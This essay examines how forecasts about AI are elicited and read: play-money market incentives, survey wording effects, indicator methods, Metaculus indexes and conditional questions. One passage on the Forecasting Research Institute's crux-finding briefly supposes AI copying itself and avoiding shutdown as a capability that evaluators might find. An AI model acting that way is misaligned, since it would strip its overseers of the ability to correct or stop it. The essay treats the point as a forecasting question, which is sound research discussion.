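A reader on Astral Codex Ten offered $1,000 to anyone who would bet that AI would take their job, but conceded that by then the money might be worth less than ten bottle caps. His reasoning resembles the second row. A trader on the 2027 AGI market thought the only reasonable bet was everything on No, since people would be "done for anyways" if AGI existed and would have no use for mana. Another trader told him that he would still be alive and well.

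The last row also matters because a translator who expects AGI to end her career may need money far more if AGI arrives than if it doesn't. It makes sense for her to buy Yes as insurance, even at a price above her real estimate. Since w differs between people and nobody reports it, a reader can't correct the price by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky can therefore spend the money before any catastrophe. But these terms are equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so a person might accept them because they feared AI or because they wanted to borrow.

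### Money tied up for decades

Traders have less reason to correct mistakes in questions that take years to resolve. In April 2025, RemNi's series had AGI before 2038 at 79% and AGI before 2039 at 78%, although the second can't be less likely than the first. A trader could have bought Yes on the later date for 0.78 mana and No on the earlier one for 0.21. At least one of the two shares must pay 1 mana, and both pay if AGI arrives during 2038, so the trader would profit whenever AGI arrived, or if it never did. But the guaranteed profit is only about 1%, and the trader might have to wait more than 13 years for it.

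The same delay can keep a market's price far from what anyone believes. If a trader can earn 5% a year on other bets, one mana paid in 15 years is worth 0.48 mana today. That trader won't pay more than 0.48 mana for a No share on extinction within 15 years, even if they consider extinction impossible. The price of Yes could stay at 40% or 50% because no one is willing to bet it down. In the market on the five futures, which runs until 2150, one mana paid at the end is worth about 0.002 mana today.

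### Do play-money forecasters answer honestly anyway?

Mana buys very little, so traders may not try to maximise it. Many seem to use these markets to record what they think. One trader on Reeves's market wrote that he cared "more about accurate vibes than fake internet points". The 30% price for Paperclipalypse also fits this explanation, because people who cared only about profit would have little reason to buy shares that pay out after human extinction.

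The 30% price could be a sincere estimate, but it could also be a figure that no one had a reason to change. Nobody earns a worthwhile return by betting it down before 2150, and the creator has said that he will be guided by the price.

If good faith keeps such prices sensible, the market works as a survey that gives more weight to people with more mana. Surveys can be useful, and a price close to expert survey results would suggest that traders aren't wildly insincere. But the usual reason to trust a market over a survey is that someone who knows better can profit by correcting the price, and that incentive is missing for questions about extinction or anything that resolves in 2150.

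## Several questions in place of one

The wording of a survey question can change the answer more than a year of rapid progress in AI does. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In autumn 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals.

### One event with two dates

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked different people about nearly the same event in two ways. Some were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to set aside work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

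| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. So 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, not a year the typical respondent named.

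Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the average forecasts put the automation of every occupation 69 years after the automation of every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) had found a similar gap among 352 researchers, whose forecasts reached a 50% chance after about 45 years for every task and 122 years for every occupation.

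Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, so respondents already had difficult examples in mind. Some may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that people may expect humans to bar AI from at least one job, which would be enough to delay the automation of *all* occupations. That would explain the late date only if respondents weren't using the survey's definition.

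The form of the question affected the answers even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied probabilities. Respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away.

These dates are now of historical interest. In the same survey, the forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, and AI solved one in less than three. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that its results "should be out soon", replying to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (2025). But in early 2026, RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting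 and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed its own panel, but with different definitions, so it is unclear whether the gap between tasks and occupations has lasted.

Anyone who quotes a single date from such a survey is also choosing a wording. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* has only the earlier date in its headline, and it presented the survey as new in October 2025, when a journal published it, though people had answered two years earlier. A headline with 2116 would have been just as accurate and more reassuring. Replacing "task" with "occupation" moves the date by 69 years, while the date for every task moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. A reader needs the wording and the year people answered, and preferably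 both dates.

Even specialists misread the questions. The RAND report says that the 2116 estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises the institute for reporting forecast shares as probabilities. Panellists had forecast what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for 2030, and the institute reported a 23% share for rapid progress as a 23% chance. A forecast share can differ completely from a probability, because someone who is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario may think there is no chance that it will be the most popular choice.

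### Reading several answers together

Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions about one concept. This partly makes up for the flaws in each proxy, because if the flaws differ, they are less likely to mislead in the same direction. Suppose forecasters give an 80% chance that by 2035 AI will be able to do most office tasks, 50% that most large firms will use it for them, 15% that office employment will have halved, and 5% that the economy will have grown by 15% in a year. Together, the four figures show that these forecasters doubt AI's effects much more than its abilities, which no single figure would show. The long gap between Metaculus' dates for transformative AI and for 30% growth is also informative because it compares answers to different questions.

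Putting all the questions to the same people can also expose contradictions. In the AI Impacts survey, different people answered about tasks and about occupations, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. Metaculus can place related questions on one page as a "question group", which its *FAQ* says makes conflicting forecasts easier to see. But the site doesn't force the answers to agree, so its medians for several outcomes can add up to more than 100% even if only one of them can happen.

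### From a scenario to a set of indicators

A reader with twenty forecasts still has to turn them into a judgement. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, set out a method for doing so at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. They wanted to know which of three scenarios the world of 2025 would resemble. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", the AI industry booms while tensions between the United States and China rise. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry booms and tensions ease. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the industry declines and relies more on defence money. The method has five steps:

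1. Break each scenario down into predictors, the trends that would come before it. Rising US–China tension, for example, is a predictor of two of the scenarios.
2. Find one or more measurable indicators for each predictor. For tension, they chose trade between the two countries, a type of American visa issued to Chinese citizens, unfavourable public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.
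3. Project each indicator forward from its past values and ask a crowd for its own forecast. CSET's forecasting site, Foretell, had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students.
4. Compare the two. The difference is the "trend departure". The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection.
5. Divide each departure by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, so that steady and erratic indicators share a scale, and then average. The interval for trade was $156 billion wide, which gives a score of 0.9.

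The other three indicators of tension scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the simple average was 0.6. If trade counted for half the total and airspace for a tenth, the average would be 0.8.

Page and colleagues thought the forecasts favoured the two scenarios with rising tension. They chose not to combine the predictors into one score per scenario, because with so few predictors that would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting them. For example, in the first year of the pandemic, remote jobs for software engineers departed from their trend by 5.2, while no other predictor departed by more than 0.6. Because remote work counted as a sign of the Virtually Integrated scenario, a plain average would have given that scenario 0.86, against 0.33 for Tense Economic-Security Balance, even though three of Virtually Integrated's five predictors were evidence against it. That average would have picked the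 wrong scenario, since the AI industry has boomed and tensions have risen.

An early CSET analysis of 16 resolved questions suggested that the crowd might be good at spotting departures from trend. In January 2022, according to CSET, Foretell became part of a larger forecasting programme to support American government policy.

### A number from −100 to 100

Metaculus argues that precise questions tend to be too narrow to give useful answers or too poorly specified to forecast. In January 2025 it introduced "indexes", which combine several precise questions into one number between −100 and 100, a step that Page and colleagues had avoided. Whoever creates an index chooses the questions and gives each a weight. The weight's size reflects how informative the question is, and its sign shows whether a Yes should raise or lower the index.

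Metaculus states the formula in words, as the weighted average of the component questions. If p is the probability of Yes and w is the weight with its sign, an equation that fits this description is

index = 100 × Σ w(2p − 1) / Σ |w|.

The term 2p − 1 converts a probability into a number between −1 and 1, so a question at 50% adds nothing. Suppose an index of readiness for AGI has three questions:

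| Question | Chance of Yes | Weight | w(2p − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the law require independent audits of AI developers? | 20% | 3 | −1.8 |
| Will there be a public register of AI incidents? | 80% | 3 | 1.8 |
| Will an AI system cause a major accident? | 30% | −2 | 0.8 |

The last column adds up to 0.8 and the weights, ignoring their signs, add up to 8, so the index is 10. If the author decides that audits matter more and raises their weight from 3 to 5, the audit question contributes −3.0. The column then adds up to −0.4 and the weights to 10, so the index falls to −4. It now indicates that the world is slightly unready instead of slightly ready, although no forecaster has changed their mind.

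### What the average leaves out

According to Metaculus, the current value of an index is in some sense a forecast of its final value, once all the questions have resolved. But the same value can describe very different expectations. Ten equally weighted questions at 50% each give an index of 0. If the questions are independent, the index has about a two-thirds chance of ending between −20 and 20. If they all depend on a single election, it will end at either −100 or 100.

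Correlated questions can also give one event too much weight. A single law could require audits and create a register of incidents, and two of the three questions in the example would then resolve Yes.

Someone also has to decide which questions belong in the index and whether each should raise or lower it. A person who thinks that audits would mainly delay work on defences against AI might give the audit question a negative weight. Such disputes are easier to see in politics. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) is a plain average of 39 questions chosen by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists. In a comment on the index, a critic objected that left-wing academics had listed things they expected the current administration to do and had left out questions that would reflect badly on the previous one. Metaculus replied that the group had also harshly criticised the Biden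 administration.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* gives a subtler example. One question about bribery mentions purchases of an official's cryptocurrency, a form of corruption that the essay says has so far been Republican. Including it may be fair, but nobody can prove that the question writers searched equally hard for forms that Democrats favour. According to the essay, this problem should shrink if the list stays fixed, because people choosing questions in 2025 couldn't tailor them to the politicians of 2035. Changes in a fixed index may also be easier to trust than its level. The forecast for 2027–28 fell from 47% in late 2025 to 39%, which a biased choice of questions wouldn't by itself explain.

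### How the AGI readiness index has fared

Metaculus developed its first index at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. Participants assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030 and named three things they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They narrowed the suggestions to eight questions, and each participant divided ten points among them. Two questions tied for first place, one about legislation that would make developers follow their safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents.

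Metaculus has kept its *AGI Readiness Index* but has been slow to build on it. In September 2025, one of the index's eight questions, about a global treaty on distributing the benefits of AI, was still unfinished. In July 2026, Metaculus listed the index with eight questions, alongside the democracy index and a 21-question index of how quickly society is adopting AI. The list did not include two other indexes, on AI for the public good and on China's capabilities, that Metaculus had said in January 2025 were in development. Nobody can grade the readiness forecasts until about 2030, and even accurate forecasts won't show whether these eight questions were the right ones.

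The index also drops its designers' starting assumption that AGI is about to arrive. Its treaty question is only whether a treaty will exist before 2 January 2030. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2030. Suppose also that a treaty has a 30% chance if AGI is coming, because governments would see the signs, and a 5% chance otherwise. Forecasters should then give the treaty a 10% chance, although the figure relevant to readiness is 30%.

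### Asking what follows if the proxy happens

Forecasters answering a conditional question would give that 30% directly. Metaculus offers conditional questions in pairs, and its *FAQ* gives the example of "If it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" and "If it does not rain today, will it rain tomorrow?" If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the second question and scores only the first.

A pair of forecasts, one assuming the proxy happens and one assuming it doesn't, shows how much forecasters would learn about the target from the proxy. Suppose forecasters see a 60% chance that by 2028 AI will be able to complete nearly all freelance projects. They give transformative AI by 2035 a 40% chance if that happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Their overall probability of transformative AI by 2035 is then 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%, or 28%. A forecast on a necessary condition alone would have given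 only an upper limit on that probability. If both conditional forecasts were 28%, the freelance question would be useless as a guide to transformative AI, however well drafted it was.

METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to put conditional questions to eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. One question was how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Metaculus has a series of questions about the world five years after AGI. In July 2026, the median of 35 forecasts for world economic growth in that series was 7.4% a year, far below the commonly used thresholds of 15% and 30%. The RAND report recommends asking how forecasts would change under different policies, because a probability alone doesn't help an official choose between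 them.

Conditional questions also have limits. Metaculus builds its conditional pairs only from existing yes/no questions, so someone still has to write a version of the target that a resolver can settle. If a condition has a 2% chance of being met, Metaculus will annul the forecast 98% of the time, which gives forecasters little reason to work on it. A conditional probability also needn't reflect cause and effect. Forecasters might think an AI disaster is more likely if Congress passes a strict law, because Congress is more likely to pass one after a series of alarming accidents.

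### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to find questions that might bring their views closer. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

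The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would usually resolve by 2030 and were expected to change people's views the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. A No would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have improved for years without showing such abilities.

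By the institute's estimate, though, one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. It is hard to do better partly because a consistent forecaster's current probability is already an average of what they would believe after a Yes and after a No, weighted by the chance of each. In an invented example, a worried forecaster at 20% thinks a Yes is 40% likely, and would move to 26% after a Yes or 16% after a No. A sceptic at 0.12% thinks a Yes is 10% likely, and would move to 0.75% after a Yes or 0.05% after a No. A No would narrow the gap from about 20 points to 16, but a Yes would widen it to about 25, even though the sceptic's probability would rise about sixfold.

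The near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities did not seem to be strong cruxes, although most forecasting questions about AI's impact concern one or the other. Both groups expected AI to surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. A question about AGI by 2100 would therefore hardly have distinguished them. They disagreed about when AI would then replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

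The institute didn't measure how strongly the cruxes were correlated, so it doesn't know how participants would respond in 2030 if several resolved Yes together.

### The case for a vague target

All these methods start from precise questions and try to work back to what people want to know. In a 2026 online discussion of AI timelines, an essayist defended forecasting the vague target directly. The essayist wanted to know how long people have left to influence how AI turns out, for example by finding a way to keep it under control. A precise substitute, such as the year in which AI could replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs, would require a second forecast of how that year relates to the deadline for influencing AI.

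The 99% threshold also risks what Parallel Forecast calls failed parameter tuning. The date could depend on whether more than 1% of remote jobs stay with humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, even though that has no bearing on the danger. A reader of AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey objected to the survey's two dates much as Kokotajlo objected to GDP. The reader argued that AI could kill everyone before machines had learned to do every task or every occupation.

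These are good objections to treating a precise date as the deadline. But nobody can score a forecast of a vague target, so forecasters can't build a track record and readers can't tell who is good at this kind of forecasting. Readers also can't tell whether a forecaster who names 2032 and another who names 2045 disagree about the future or only about the meaning of "transformative".

Someone who forecasts the vague target directly still has to make the second forecast, of how AI's abilities relate to that target, but makes it privately. This may be good enough for planning their own career, since they know what they mean. Other people are better served by a precise forecast and the conditional probabilities that connect it to the target. Those probabilities may be impossible to score, but readers can at least replace the ones they doubt. In the freelance example, a reader who thinks transformative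 AI has only a 20% chance of following, instead of 40%, can lower the overall figure from 28% to 16%.
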